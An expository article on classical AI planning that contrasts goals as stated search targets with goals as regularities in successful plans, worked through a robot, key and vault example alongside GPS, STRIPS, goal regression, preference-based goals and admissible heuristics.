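# Goals as search targets and goals as regularities in plans

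## What a plan is, and what the two views of goals claim

In artificial intelligence, planning is the task of finding a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a desired one. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) traces the field to about 1966, when researchers needed a way to give a wheeled robot some autonomy. Its applications include freight logistics, a NASA deep-space mission, the card game bridge, and video games.

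Programs and people both plan towards goals, but researchers disagree about what a goal is. On the target view, which is standard in classical AI, a goal is a condition, stated in advance, that the program tries to satisfy. On the regularity view, goals and subgoals are patterns in plans that reliably lead to desired states. To find out whether an animal, a person or a trained network has a goal, someone who holds the target view would look for a stored description of the outcome, while someone who holds the regularity view would look for something that the successful plans have in common.

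### A robot, a key and a vault

Most of what follows uses one small example. A robot moves between three rooms: a Hall, a Closet and a Vault. The Hall and the Closet are open to each other, but the only way into the Vault is through a locked door from the Hall. The key is in the Closet. The robot can take it there and never puts it down afterward. To unlock the door, the robot must be in the Hall with the key, and it cannot lock the door again. The robot starts in the Hall and must reach the Vault.

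A state is a complete description of the world at one moment, as the planner represents it. Here it consists only of which room the robot is in, whether it has the key, and whether the door is locked. The colour of the walls is not part of the state because the planner does not represent it. Anderson (1993), writing on the psychology of problem solving, pointed out that "state" can mean either the external situation or someone's internal coding of it. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whose General Problem Solver was among the earliest planning programs, usually meant the internal coding, which is also the sense used here.

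An operator is an action described by the conditions it needs and the changes it makes. The format comes from *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), a technical note on a planning program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Each operator has a name, a precondition, a list of statements to add to the description of the world and a list of statements to delete from it. Anything on neither list stays the same, so the operator for walking to the Closet doesn't need to state that the door stays locked. The robot has six operators.

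| Operator | Needs | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Closet | robot in Hall | robot in Closet | robot in Hall |
| Return to Hall | robot in Closet | robot in Hall | robot in Closet |
| Take key | robot in Closet, key in Closet | robot has key | key in Closet |
| Unlock | robot in Hall, robot has key, door locked | door unlocked | door locked |
| Enter Vault | robot in Hall, door unlocked | robot in Vault | robot in Hall |
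| Leave Vault | robot in Vault, door unlocked | robot in Hall | robot in Vault |

If a state *s* is a set of true statements, an operator applies in *s* when everything in its "needs" column belongs to *s*, and the next state is $(s \setminus \text{deletes}) \cup \text{adds}$. Applying an operator changes only the planner's description and does not move the robot. Nilsson and Fikes warn readers to distinguish the operator from the routine that drives the robot.

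Three rooms, two possibilities for the key and two for the door give twelve combinations. The robot can reach only seven of them from its starting point.

| State | Robot in | Has key? | Door | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hall | no | locked | start |
| 2 | Closet | no | locked | |
| 3 | Closet | yes | locked | |
| 4 | Hall | yes | locked | |
| 5 | Hall | yes | unlocked | |
| 6 | Vault | yes | unlocked | success |
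| 7 | Closet | yes | unlocked | |

Three of the missing five would need an unlocked door and a robot that had never held the key, and the other two would put the robot in the Vault behind a locked door.

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a state that satisfies the goal. Each action must be applicable in the state where it is taken. The shortest plan for the robot has five actions: go to the Closet, take the key, return to the Hall, unlock the door, and enter the Vault. It passes through states 1 to 6 in order.

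There are other plans, exactly four of which have seven actions. In the first, the robot walks to the Closet, comes back without the key, and has to go again. In the second, it carries the key back to the Closet before unlocking the door. In the third, it unlocks the door and then makes an unnecessary visit to the Closet, which is the only way to reach state 7. In the fourth, it enters the Vault, leaves, and enters again. Longer plans repeat such detours, and since nothing limits the number of detours, there are infinitely many plans.

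The example is "classical" in Aiello and Georgievski's sense, meaning that the planner knows the whole state, each action has one certain outcome, and only the robot's actions change the state.

### Goal conditions, final goals and subgoals

A goal condition is a formula that is true in exactly the states that count as success. The robot's goal condition is "the robot is in the Vault", which is true in only one reachable state, state 6. Most goal conditions are less specific. Aiello and Georgievski use a similar puzzle about a person shut inside a home without the keys, who needs to be outside with them. Two states count as success, one with the door open and one with it locked, because the condition does not mention the door. A formula can also leave open which object must satisfy it. Nilsson and Fikes write the task "push a box to place *b*" as $\exists u\,(\text{BOX}(u) \wedge \text{AT}(u,b))$,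 or "there is some box that is at *b*".

*Where do goals come from?* (2014), a paper on how machines might acquire goals of their own, defines a goal as "an equivalence set of world states" that an agent, in a certain situation, desires to achieve by its own action. The states are equivalent in that they all satisfy the goal, though they may differ in everything it leaves out. Under this definition, a condition that is true in some states and false in others is not necessarily a goal. "It is raining" is such a condition, but it is not a goal for a robot that can't affect the weather or is indifferent to it. Much of the dispute between the two views concerns what must be added to a goal condition to make it a goal.

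Some goals also concern the route. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) gives the example of someone walking to a park who would like a coffee on the way. Only some routes to the park pass a café. A classical planner can handle this by adding the fact "has had coffee" to the state and a matching clause to the goal. The paper goes further and defines a goal as a preference over distributions of experience, meaning a ranking of probability distributions over courses of events. The Vault example doesn't need this broader definition.

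A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. A subgoal is an intermediate condition that an agent pursues because reaching it helps to reach a further goal. *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (Stefik and Price, 2024) describes a small child who wants water, finds the spigot on the refrigerator out of reach, and pushes a footstool underneath it. The child cares where the stool stands only because standing on it brings the spigot within reach.

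In the problem as stated, the robot's final goal is to be in the Vault, though whoever set the task presumably wants something inside. Having the key and having the door unlocked are subgoals. The condition alone doesn't determine whether it is a final goal or a subgoal. "Have the key" is true in five of the seven reachable states regardless of the robot's goal, and it would be the final goal for a robot that collected keys.

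### The two views

On the target view, a goal is a specified condition that reasoning or search is meant to satisfy. The condition exists before the plan, because somebody wrote it down or the program derived it from another condition. This is the usual view in classical AI. Stefik and Price, for example, say that an agent's goals are represented as desired states. Similarly, Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, say that a goal in classical planning typically amounts to a predicate on states of affairs, meaning a test that each state passes or fails.

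The planner then derives the condition "have the key" by reasoning back from the Vault. To be in the Vault, the robot must enter it, and entering requires an unlocked door. The only operator that adds "door unlocked" is Unlock, which requires the key. The planner therefore has a new condition to satisfy before it has worked out any complete plan, and possibly before it has located the key.

On the regularity view, goals and subgoals are patterns in plans that reliably lead to desired states. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for a version of this view. Every plan that ends in the Vault, however long, includes a stretch in which the robot has the key and the door is still locked. Once the robot has the key, the same remaining steps work whether it went straight to the Closet or wandered in and out a dozen times first. "Have the key" is a name for what these plans share. The pattern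 exists even if nobody wrote the condition down beforehand, although a planner that notices it can then use it.

The word "reliably" allows for exceptions. The Vault example has none, but in a real building the key may snap in the lock, so a plan can contain the pattern and still fail. The definition also takes desired states as given. This makes it easier to apply to the key than to the Vault, and someone can hold the regularity view about subgoals without holding it about final goals.

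Having the key is therefore a subgoal on both views, and the same states satisfy it. On the target view, it is a subgoal because a line of reasoning produced it and a search now aims at it, while on the regularity view it is a subgoal because of its place in the plans that work.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The two views of goals are answers to the question of what a goal is. How a system finds a plan and why subgoals help are separate questions, though an answer to one of the three can look like an answer to another.

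Abel and Ho distinguish the form of a goal, which is how an agent represents it, from its meaning, which is the behaviour it marks out as good. Their example is someone who wants to eat out less and someone who wants to cook at home more. Nearly the same behaviour satisfies both goals, but the second is probably a better starting point for planning, since it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid. If two different representations can produce the same behaviour, watching the robot fetch the key and open the door will not show which of them it has, or whether it represents the key as a goal at all.

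A planner may find a plan by trying actions forwards from the start, reasoning backwards from the goal, or looking up a plan that worked before. Nilsson and Fikes had a practical reason to keep this procedure separate from the goal. An earlier system, by Cordell Green, turned the whole problem into one theorem and used a general proof program to prove it. That mixed a search through possible situations with a different kind of search, for a proof that a given situation satisfies the goal, and Nilsson and Fikes judged the result grossly inefficient. In their own design, a theorem prover checks whether the goal holds in a given situation, and another mechanism looks for the actions. Both systems state their goals as logical formulas, so the target view fits both.

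The Vault example shows the same independence in the opposite case, where a plan has a regularity that was never a search target. Consider a program that tries every action from state 1, then every action from each state it has reached, and stops when the robot is in the Vault. The robot has at most two actions available in each of the seven states, so this search takes very little computation. The program finds the five-action plan without ever forming the condition "have the key". On the target view, the program did not have that subgoal, since it tested only for being in the Vault. On the regularity view, the subgoal is in the plan regardless of how the program found it.

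A third way of talking about goals comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Amir and colleagues note that people in that field often use "end goals" for highly rewarding states and "subgoals" for states from which the program can expect a lot of reward. A robot trained this way would learn to give states with the key a high value. This seems to fall between the two views, because the program stores a number for each state and consults it when choosing what to do, but it learned that number from experience of what tends to lead to reward.

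Subgoals help mostly because they reduce the amount of search. In one logistics example from Aiello and Georgievski, with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, there are 45 million ways to carry out a single loading action, so nobody can try all sequences of such actions. Stefik and Price credit Herbert Simon with explaining why intermediate points, which he called "planning islands", reduce search so much. If a planner has three actions to choose from at each of ten steps, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences. Given a condition that must hold halfway, it can instead solve two five-step problems, each with 3⁵, or 243, sequences, for a total of 486.

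How much search a subgoal saves depends on choosing a good halfway point. A robot that took "be in the Closet with the door unlocked" as a subgoal could achieve it, but would then need seven actions instead of five. The saving is the same whether the planner derived the halfway condition as a target or learned it as a pattern from earlier plans, so the fact that subgoals reduce search is no evidence for either view.

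## A goal as a condition that search must satisfy

The strongest case for the target view comes from planning programs whose designers took it literally. Someone gives such a program a goal condition, and the program works out subgoals by comparing the condition with what is already true. An early example is the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Newell, Simon and Clifford Shaw presented at a conference in Paris in June 1959. The magazine Computers and Automation (1959) printed their paper the following month.

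### Means-ends analysis in the General Problem Solver

Newell, Shaw and Simon asked college students to think aloud while solving problems in symbolic logic. They then wrote GPS to describe the students' behaviour as closely as they could, intending it partly as a theory of human thinking.

GPS works on objects, such as formulas or chess positions, and on operators that turn one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards. It has three types of goal:

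- transform object *a* into object *b*;
- reduce a particular difference between *a* and *b*;
- apply a particular operator to *a*.

To transform *a* into *b*, GPS finds the most important difference between them and tries to reduce it. To reduce the difference, it looks up the operators that affect that kind of difference in a table and tries to apply one. To apply the operator, it checks whether *a* is the kind of input the operator requires. If not, GPS sets a subgoal of transforming *a* into a suitable input and pursues it in the same way.

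This procedure is means-ends analysis. The paper illustrates it with a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference between what the parent has and what the parent wants is distance, and a car changes distance. The car needs a new battery, a repair shop has batteries, and the parent could telephone the shop to say that the car needs one.

One logic problem in the paper is short enough to follow in full. In modern notation, GPS starts with $R \wedge (\neg P \rightarrow Q)$, "R, and if not P then Q", and has to derive $(Q \vee P) \wedge R$, "Q or P, and R". GPS has twelve rules for rewriting formulas, three of which come up here.

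| Rule | Rewrites | Difference that leads GPS to it |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | $A \wedge B$ as $B \wedge A$, or $A \vee B$ as $B \vee A$ | position |
| R5 | $A \vee B$ as $\neg(\neg A \wedge \neg B)$ | connective |
| R6 | $A \rightarrow B$ as $\neg A \vee B$ | connective |

GPS also ranks differences. A variable missing from one formula matters most, the order of the parts matters least, and differences of connective ("and", "or", "if") fall in between. Any difference between the whole formulas outranks a difference inside one of their parts.

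1. GPS compares the two formulas and finds a difference of position, since *R* is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The table leads it to R1, which fits, and the result is $(\neg P \rightarrow Q) \wedge R$.
2. GPS compares this with the target. The left-hand parts have different connectives, "if" in one and "or" in the other. The table leads it first to R5, but R5 needs an "or" formula as its input. To supply one, GPS would have to remove a difference of connective, which is no easier than the task it is already working on, so it rejects that goal.
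3. GPS tries the next rule in the table, R6, which fits. The two negations in front of *P* cancel, and the result is $(P \vee Q) \wedge R$.
4. Only the order of *P* and *Q* is still wrong. R1 swaps them, the formula is now identical to the target, and GPS stops.

GPS sets up sixteen goals along the way, including the one it rejects. It gets the subgoal of changing "if" into "or" by comparing the current formula with the target formula, without having been given any successful derivations. Even the goal of applying an operator, which names an action, becomes a condition as soon as GPS works on it, because GPS has to satisfy the operator's input requirements.

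Besides the goal, GPS needed the table and the ranking, which the authors supplied. They thought it would be easy to write a program that filled in the table by comparing the two sides of each rule. They called GPS "general" because the methods stay the same when the subject changes. Given a new set of operators and differences for trigonometry, it proves that $(\tan x + \cot x)\sin x \cos x = 1$ in 33 goals.

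Means-ends analysis looks only one step ahead, so GPS also has a method called planning. It drops some of the detail from a problem, solves the simpler version, and uses the solution as a guide to the original. In one example, GPS ignores connectives and order, so that $(R \rightarrow \neg P) \wedge (\neg R \rightarrow Q)$ becomes (PR)(QR), and the target $\neg(\neg Q \wedge P)$ becomes (PQ). The simplified problem has several solutions. The first fails when GPS tries to carry it out on the real formulas. The second works, and its steps are to extract the left half, extract the right half and chain them together. Each step becomes a goal of applying a particular operator. GPS still sets these subgoals before it has a detailed plan, but it derives them from a rough plan rather than from a list of differences.

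### When a description becomes a goal

The target view has to say what a goal needs besides a condition, since "it is raining" is a condition but not a goal for a robot that can't affect the weather. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (2005), in *Common Sense*, took his answer from a simplified version of GPS, which he called a difference-engine. It holds a description of some possible situation, detects differences between that situation and the present one, and keeps applying techniques that may reduce them. On Minsky's account, to have a goal is to have such a process actively running, and without one a person merely imagines the situation.

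The account also explains where subgoals come from, since each difference that the process has to remove becomes a subgoal. In Minsky's example, Joan is in Boston and wants to present a proposal in New York the next day. Her subgoals are to travel the 200 miles to the meeting, finish her presentation, and pay for the journey.

Minsky allowed the description to be as little as a rough sketch of a future scene or a single property. He counted the processes that keep a baby's temperature normal, by sweating or shivering, as difference-engines. This makes the target view easier to defend, because a system can have a goal without storing anything like a formula. It also makes the view harder to test, because someone looking for a stored description of the outcome may have to accept a set point in a control loop as one.

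### The STRIPS formalism

STRIPS makes the idea of a difference more exact. It describes the world in logic, so the difference between the present and the goal is a set of statements that are not yet true. According to a later retrospective by Fikes and Nilsson, planning research concentrated for many years on this way of posing problems, often using the STRIPS representation.

In the simplified version that Aiello and Georgievski give, a planning problem is a tuple $\langle F, O, I, G \rangle$. *F* is the set of facts that can be true or false, *O* is the set of operators, *I* is the set of facts true at the start, and *G* is the set of facts that must be true at the end. For the robot and the vault,

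- *F* = {in Hall, in Closet, in Vault, key in Closet, has key, locked, unlocked};
- *O* = the six operators, from Go to Closet to Leave Vault;
- *I* = {in Hall, key in Closet, locked};
- *G* = {in Vault}.

A state *s* is a subset of *F*, and it satisfies the goal when $G \subseteq s$. The seven facts have 2⁷ = 128 subsets, but only the twelve counted earlier make sense as descriptions of the robot's world.

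The facts that an operator *o* needs, adds and deletes are written pre(*o*), add(*o*) and del(*o*). As before, the planner finds the next state by removing del(*o*) from *s* and then adding add(*o*). Aiello and Georgievski add first and then delete. The order makes no difference in the vault, where no operator adds and deletes the same fact, but it can matter elsewhere. The 1971 journal paper by Nilsson and Fikes has an operator for pushing a box from *m* to *n*, which deletes "robot at *m*" and adds "robot at *n*". If *m* and *n* are the same place, a planner that deletes last removes the fact it has just added, and the new state has no location for the robot.

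The rule also carries every unlisted fact over to the next state. In Green's earlier theorem-proving system, the user had to state explicitly what each action leaves unchanged, for example that a box stays put when the robot walks across the room. Nilsson and Fikes call the difficulty of handling all these non-effects the frame problem. Each of the six operators in the vault example changes two facts and leaves five unchanged, so writing out the non-effects one at a time would take thirty extra statements.

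STRIPS searches much as GPS does. It tries to prove the goal from the initial facts. If it can't, it treats the unfinished proof as the difference, looks for an operator whose effects would let the proof continue, and makes that operator's precondition the next subgoal. On the vault problem, it would fail to prove "in Vault", pick Enter Vault, and find that the door is locked. That would lead it to Unlock, then to Take key for the missing key, then to Go to Closet, which it can apply immediately.

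From then on STRIPS applies each operator as soon as its precondition holds. After the robot takes the key, STRIPS rechecks the precondition of Unlock, which fails because the robot is now in the wrong room. It therefore adds Return to Hall, a step that wasn't in the plan when it first chose Unlock. Enter Vault, the first operator it chose, comes last in the finished plan.

### Working backwards from the Vault

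A planner can also do all its reasoning backwards, before it applies any operator. This is goal regression, which means going from a goal to what must hold before the action that achieves it. *Regression Planning*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defines it as a search whose steps lead from one set of conditions to another. If *g* is the set of facts the planner wants and *a* is the action it proposes to take last, then just before *a* the following facts must hold:

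$$\text{regress}(g, a) = \text{pre}(a) \cup (g \setminus \text{add}(a)).$$

The planner removes from the goal *g* the facts that the action *a* will make true and adds the facts that *a* requires. The action must add at least one fact in *g* and delete none, and the resulting set must not contain a contradiction, such as the robot being in two rooms at once. If these conditions hold, the robot can take *a* in any state that satisfies the new set, and *g* will be true afterwards.

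For example, suppose *g* is {in Hall, unlocked} and *a* is Unlock. Unlock adds "unlocked", and removing that from *g* leaves {in Hall}. Unlock's preconditions are {in Hall, has key, locked}, so the combined set is {in Hall, has key, locked}. Repeating this calculation from the final goal gives six sets.

| What must hold | Action that leads to the row above |
|---|---|
| in Vault | |
| in Hall, unlocked | Enter Vault |
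| in Hall, has key, locked | Unlock |
| in Closet, has key, locked | Return to Hall |
| in Closet, key in Closet, locked | Take key |
| in Hall, key in Closet, locked | Go to Closet |

The starting state satisfies the last row, so the search stops. Reading the actions from the bottom up gives the five-action plan. "Locked" is on the list because Unlock works only on a locked door.

At several rows the planner has a choice of actions, and some choices make no progress. Unlock is one way to achieve {in Hall, unlocked}, but Leave Vault also puts the robot in the Hall. Regressing through Leave Vault gives {in Vault, unlocked}. This set contains the original goal, {in Vault}, so the robot would already have to be in the Vault before the plan could put it there. Under the textbook's rule, the planner abandons a branch whenever a new set contains every condition of an earlier set on the same branch.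 It loses nothing by doing so, because any state that satisfies the new set already satisfies the earlier one, and the actions in between are unnecessary.

The search needs one more step to find a second dead end. The robot could also arrive in the Hall by returning from the Closet, which gives {in Closet, unlocked}. Unlock can't be the action just before that, because it happens in the Hall. The only useful action is Go to Closet, which leads back to {in Hall, unlocked}.

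The planner also rules out choices that are contradictory. For instance, it can't use Take key as the last action before {in Hall, has key, locked}, because the robot would have to take the key in the Closet while standing in the Hall. According to the textbook, the operator descriptions sometimes leave such restrictions implicit. A planner without the rule that the robot can be in only one room may waste time on sets of conditions that no state could satisfy.

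The sets of conditions don't depend on where the robot starts. The planner uses the starting state only to decide when to stop, and perhaps which branch to try first. If the robot began in the Closet with the key in its hand, the same search would end two rows earlier, and the plan would have three actions.

### What an explicit goal makes possible

A planner with an explicit goal can check whether it has succeeded by testing whether $G \subseteq s$. Minsky complained that most programs specify what the computer should do but not what the actions are for, so the program cannot determine whether it achieved its purpose or what resources that took. A robot that simply carried out the list of five vault actions would have this problem. If someone had moved the key, the robot would attempt all five actions and finish in the Hall, in front of a locked door, without detecting that anything was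 wrong.

A user can also change the goal without changing anything else. If *G* becomes {in Closet, unlocked}, the same operators and search procedure produce a different plan, in which the robot fetches the key, unlocks the door and goes back to the Closet. A robot that had learned only to score states by how promising they are for reaching the Vault would have the wrong scores for this task. The planner needs no new training because its knowledge of what actions do is separate from its goal, just as GPS kept its methods separate from logic and trigonometry.

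The third advantage is completeness. A search is complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. The exhaustive forward search described earlier is complete on the vault problem. If it never revisits a state, it has at most seven states to visit, so it must stop. If the goal is for the robot to be in the Vault with the door locked, the search runs out of states and can report that no plan exists. Aiello and Georgievski note that this works for every classical planning problem because the number of states is finite. If the language can describe infinitely many states, a search can still be guaranteed to find a plan when one exists, but it may run forever when none does.

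Completeness depends on the search as well as on the goal. GPS isn't complete, because it rejects some goals without trying them, and its creators said that its heuristics, or rules of thumb, offered no guarantee of finding a solution. With an explicit goal, a designer can state that guarantee and then decide whether it is worth the computing time.

### How hard planning can be

That time can be enormous. With *n* facts there can be up to 2ⁿ states, so a problem with 300 facts may have about 10⁹⁰ states. The shortest plan can also be extremely long. For example, suppose there are twenty lamps in a row, all off. A lamp can be switched on only when it is off and every lamp to its right is on, and switching it on turns off all the lamps to its right. The lamps then behave like a binary counter. Twenty operators are enough to describe the problem, but the shortest plan for getting all the lamps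 on has 1,048,575 actions.

Aiello and Georgievski report that deciding whether a plan exists in propositional STRIPS, where facts are either true or false, is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Complete" means that plan existence is in this class and that every other problem in the class can be quickly translated into a plan-existence problem. A fast method for all STRIPS problems would therefore give a fast method for everything in PSPACE, which includes every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody has proved that such a method is impossible, but few computer scientists expect one.

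A computer can settle the question with modest memory, even when the plan itself is very long, because it doesn't have to write the plan down. To find out whether the robot can get from one state to another in at most 1,024 steps, it tries every possible halfway state in turn and checks whether each half can be done in at most 512 steps. It splits those halves in the same way, down to single actions, reusing the first half's memory for the second. With *n* facts, there are about *n* levels of splitting, and the computer has to remember one halfway state of *n* facts at each level. It therefore stores roughly *n*² facts in total, but the computation usually takes far too long to be practical.

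Restrictions on the operators make the problem easier. Aiello and Georgievski say that without delete lists the problem is still NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. If the operators also have no preconditions that require a fact to be false, it can be decided quickly whether a plan exists. Facts then only accumulate, so the planner can apply operators until nothing new becomes true and check whether the goal is among the results. Real problems rarely meet these restrictions, since a robot that enters one room, for example, has to leave another.

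These results concern the worst case, and Aiello and Georgievski warn that they may have very little bearing on typical problems in a particular domain. Anyone who wants a method for deciding whether a plan exists, for any goal and any set of operators, faces the same difficulty, whether or not they hold the target view. But a planner that works only in one building, on errands like those it has done before, may never meet a hard case.

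### Choosing among plans that all succeed

A more direct objection is that a goal condition gives the planner too little information. The five-action plan and the seven-action plans all end with the robot in the Vault, so the condition "in Vault" gives no reason to prefer the shortest. If the key is missing and no plan works, the condition doesn't help the robot choose between waiting by the door and wandering off. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, argued on these grounds that goals alone are an inadequate basis for choosing actions.

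Their example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes in which it has bananas differ in how long it took to get them, how good they are, and whether the monkey slipped on a peel along the way. Many of these outcomes are worse than many in which it has no bananas. A planner that checks only whether the monkey has bananas could lead it to one of the bad outcomes and still satisfy the goal.

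Wellman and Doyle responded by defining goals in terms of preferences. Suppose an agent can rank all the possible outcomes of its plans, with ties allowed. Describe each outcome by whether some condition γ is true in it, together with everything else about the outcome, written β. Then γ is a goal if

$$(\gamma, \beta) \succsim (\neg\gamma, \beta)$$

for every β for which both outcomes are possible, where $\succsim$ means "is at least as good as". In words, γ is a goal if having it is never worse than lacking it, other things being equal. It is a strict goal if, in addition, having it is better in at least one case. The monkey's goal now makes sense. Other things being equal, bananas are better than no bananas, even though a broken leg with bananas may be worse than good health without them.

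Whether a condition counts as a goal can depend on how we describe the "other things" that must stay fixed. Wellman and Doyle consider someone who prefers to wear a raincoat in the rain and prefers not to wear one otherwise. If the description treats wearing a raincoat and being out in the rain as separate attributes, neither wearing the coat nor going without it is a goal, because the preference reverses with the weather. But a contrived description that uses combined attributes, such as "wearing a raincoat and not out in the rain", can make wearing a raincoat a goal. Under that description, the person can't put on or take off the coat in dry conditions without changing an attribute that should stay fixed, so the only comparisons left are those made in the rain. One remedy they suggest is to look for a more basic goal, such as staying dry.

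Under this definition, a subgoal is not always a goal. Planners routinely split a goal with two parts into two separate goals, but Wellman and Doyle show that this is not always valid. Someone may want to sell one house and buy another without wanting either to happen alone. Similarly, a robot that cares only about being in the Vault is indifferent, other things being equal, between standing in the Hall with the key and standing there without it. "Have the key" is then not a strict goal, although every plan that works includes getting it.

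Wellman and Doyle separate two uses of goals in planning, which are specifying what is desirable and committing the agent to pursue it. Their definition covers only the first and leaves commitment to other theories. A subgoal is mainly a commitment, since the robot pursues the key for what it can do with it. Wellman and Doyle would therefore not conclude that the planner is wrong to pursue the key. Their preference account improves the target view's treatment of final goals, but it doesn't replace the reasoning planners use to arrive at subgoals.

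Goals alone still rank very few plans. Under them, one plan is at least as good as another if it achieves every goal the other achieves and their outcomes are otherwise the same. If time counts as part of the outcome, the five-action and seven-action vault plans differ in something other than the goal, so this rule doesn't compare them. If time doesn't count, they end in the same state and rank equally. To make the robot prefer the shorter plan, its designer has to add a preference for saving time.

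Wellman and Doyle nevertheless thought planners should keep using goals, as convenient approximations to preferences. A goal reduces the number of things a planner has to consider and provides a simple test for when to stop. A planner searching for the best outcome can't stop at the first acceptable plan, since a better one may exist. They connected this with Simon's theory of satisficing, in which an agent sets a level that counts as good enough and accepts the first option that reaches it.

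Uncertainty strengthens the case for preferences. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) describes an office robot that fetches coffee, collects mail and tidies a laboratory, and whose attempts to move might succeed only 90% of the time. If each action in the vault plan succeeded with that probability, and a failed action changed nothing, the fixed list of five actions would succeed about 59% of the time. No plan would be certain to succeed, so a planner that accepted only guaranteed plans would reject them all. A decision-theoretic planner looks for a course of action with high expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It could choose a rule that has the robot retry any action that fails.

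Boutilier and his co-authors treat classical planning as a special case of this approach, one in which actions are certain and outcomes either pass or fail. The laboratory shows why the general case is sometimes needed. The room has five levels of tidiness, and with a yes-or-no goal, someone would have to choose the level at which it counts as tidy. With a utility function, the designer can give each level its own value, and the planner can weigh more tidying against delivering the coffee late. Someone still has to specify the objective before planning begins, as the target view requires, but the objective now rates outcomes on a scale.

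## Measuring progress, ordering subgoals and backtracking

A planner can use a utility scale to choose between finished plans, but it does most of its work before it has a finished plan. During the search, it must decide which partial plan to extend and when to abandon one, so it needs to estimate whether it is getting closer to the goal.

A numerical measure of progress is usually called a heuristic evaluation function. Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, defined it as a function that takes relatively little computation and estimates the distance from a state to the goal. Without the limit on computation, the number of actions in the shortest plan from that state would be a perfect measure, but a planner that could work out that number would already have solved the problem.

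### Two estimates of the distance to the Vault

The simplest measure of the robot's progress is the number of doorways between it and the Vault, which is 1 from the Hall and 2 from the Closet. Over the five-action plan, this number goes 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, so the first correct step moves the robot farther from the Vault.

This makes hill-climbing fail. In hill-climbing, a program moves to the best-scoring neighbouring state and stops when no neighbour improves on the present one. At the start, the robot can only go to the Closet, which raises the distance from 1 to 2, so the program stops before taking a step. Letting it accept a worse score doesn't help. From the Closet, the robot can take the key, which leaves the distance at 2, or return to the Hall, which lowers it to 1. The program chooses the Hall, from which the robot can again only go to the Closet, and repeats this loop forever.

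The doorway count ignores the key and the lock. Delete relaxation produces a better estimate from the operators. The planner considers an easier problem in which actions add facts but never delete any, so a robot that walks from the Hall to the Closet counts as being in both rooms. The estimate is the length of the shortest plan for this easier problem.

| State | Shortest plan if no action deletes anything | Estimate | True distance |
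|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to Closet, Take key, Unlock, Enter Vault | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | Take key, Return to Hall, Unlock, Enter Vault | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | Return to Hall, Unlock, Enter Vault | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | Unlock, Enter Vault | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | Enter Vault | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | (none needed) | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is wrong only for state 1. In that state the robot is in the Hall, and in the easier problem it still counts as being there after it leaves, so it can fetch the key without walking back. In state 2 the robot has already left the Hall, so the relaxed plan has to include the return. The first correct step therefore leaves the estimate at 4. A hill-climber that requires improvement still gets stuck at the start, but one that accepts a tie goes to the Closet, and from then on the best-scoring action is always the correct one.

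Aiello and Georgievski's complexity results imply that a planner can quickly check whether a relaxed problem like this one has any plan. Finding the shortest relaxed plan can still be hard, so planners often use an approximation that takes less computation. For example, a planner can apply every available operator at once, add all the resulting facts, and count how many such rounds it takes for the goal to appear. On the vault problem this gives 4, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The number for state 2 is lower than before because the robot can take the key and return to the Hall in the same round.

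### Estimates that are never too high

A heuristic *h* is admissible if it never overestimates the distance to the goal. If $h^*(s)$ is the true distance from state *s*, then

$$h(s) \le h^*(s) \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

The delete-relaxation estimate is admissible because any real plan also works in the relaxed problem, where no action can remove a fact that a later action needs. The shortest relaxed plan therefore can't be longer than the shortest real one. The doorway count is also admissible because the robot must pass through at least that many doorways. A heuristic that is 0 everywhere is admissible too, but it gives the search no guidance.

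Admissibility lets a planner find a shortest plan without checking every alternative. The standard method, A*, always extends the partial plan with the smallest sum of actions taken so far and estimated actions remaining. On the vault problem, the sum is 4 at the start and 5 at every later state of the five-action plan. A detour to the Closet after unlocking the door has a sum of 5 + 2 = 7, so the planner never extends it. When A* selects a complete plan, every other partial plan has a sum at least as large. Because no estimate is too high, none of those partial plans can lead to a shorter plan.

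Haslum (2006), in *Admissible Heuristics for Automated Planning*, attributed the popularity of search to researchers' wish not to rely on vast quantities of problem-specific knowledge. Delete relaxation fits that aim well. The General Problem Solver's authors had to supply a table and a ranking of differences, whereas a planner can compute a relaxed estimate from any goal and any list of operators, and recompute it when the goal changes. This supports the target view, because the stated goal guides the search as well as determining when the planner stops.

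Korf found a problem where a clear goal gave much less help. He tested four measures of progress on a 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube, which has 3,674,160 states, few enough for a computer to calculate the true distance of each from the solution. The average distance is 8.76 moves and the maximum is 11. The first measure counted the small cubes that were in the right place and the right way round. The second gave separate points for place and orientation, and the third counted neighbouring pairs that were correct relative to each other. The fourth added up the moves each small cube would need on its own.

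For almost every value of every measure, the states with that value were on average within 10% of 8.76 moves from the solution. The main exceptions were the states that scored closest to the solved cube, which were farther from it than average. Korf concluded that people don't solve the cube by following a measure like these, though he allowed that a useful but complicated one might exist. Later programs solved the full-size cube with admissible heuristics, using large tables of precomputed distances. But simply comparing the current state with the goal, seemingly the obvious way to use an explicit target, gave Korf's program almost no guidance about which move to make.

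### Returning to an earlier choice

The basic forward search in Aiello and Georgievski's notes chooses an applicable action in each state and reports failure if there isn't one. The notes leave the choice "non-deterministic", so in practice a program has to backtrack, which means trying one action, remembering the others, and returning to them if the first doesn't lead to the goal.

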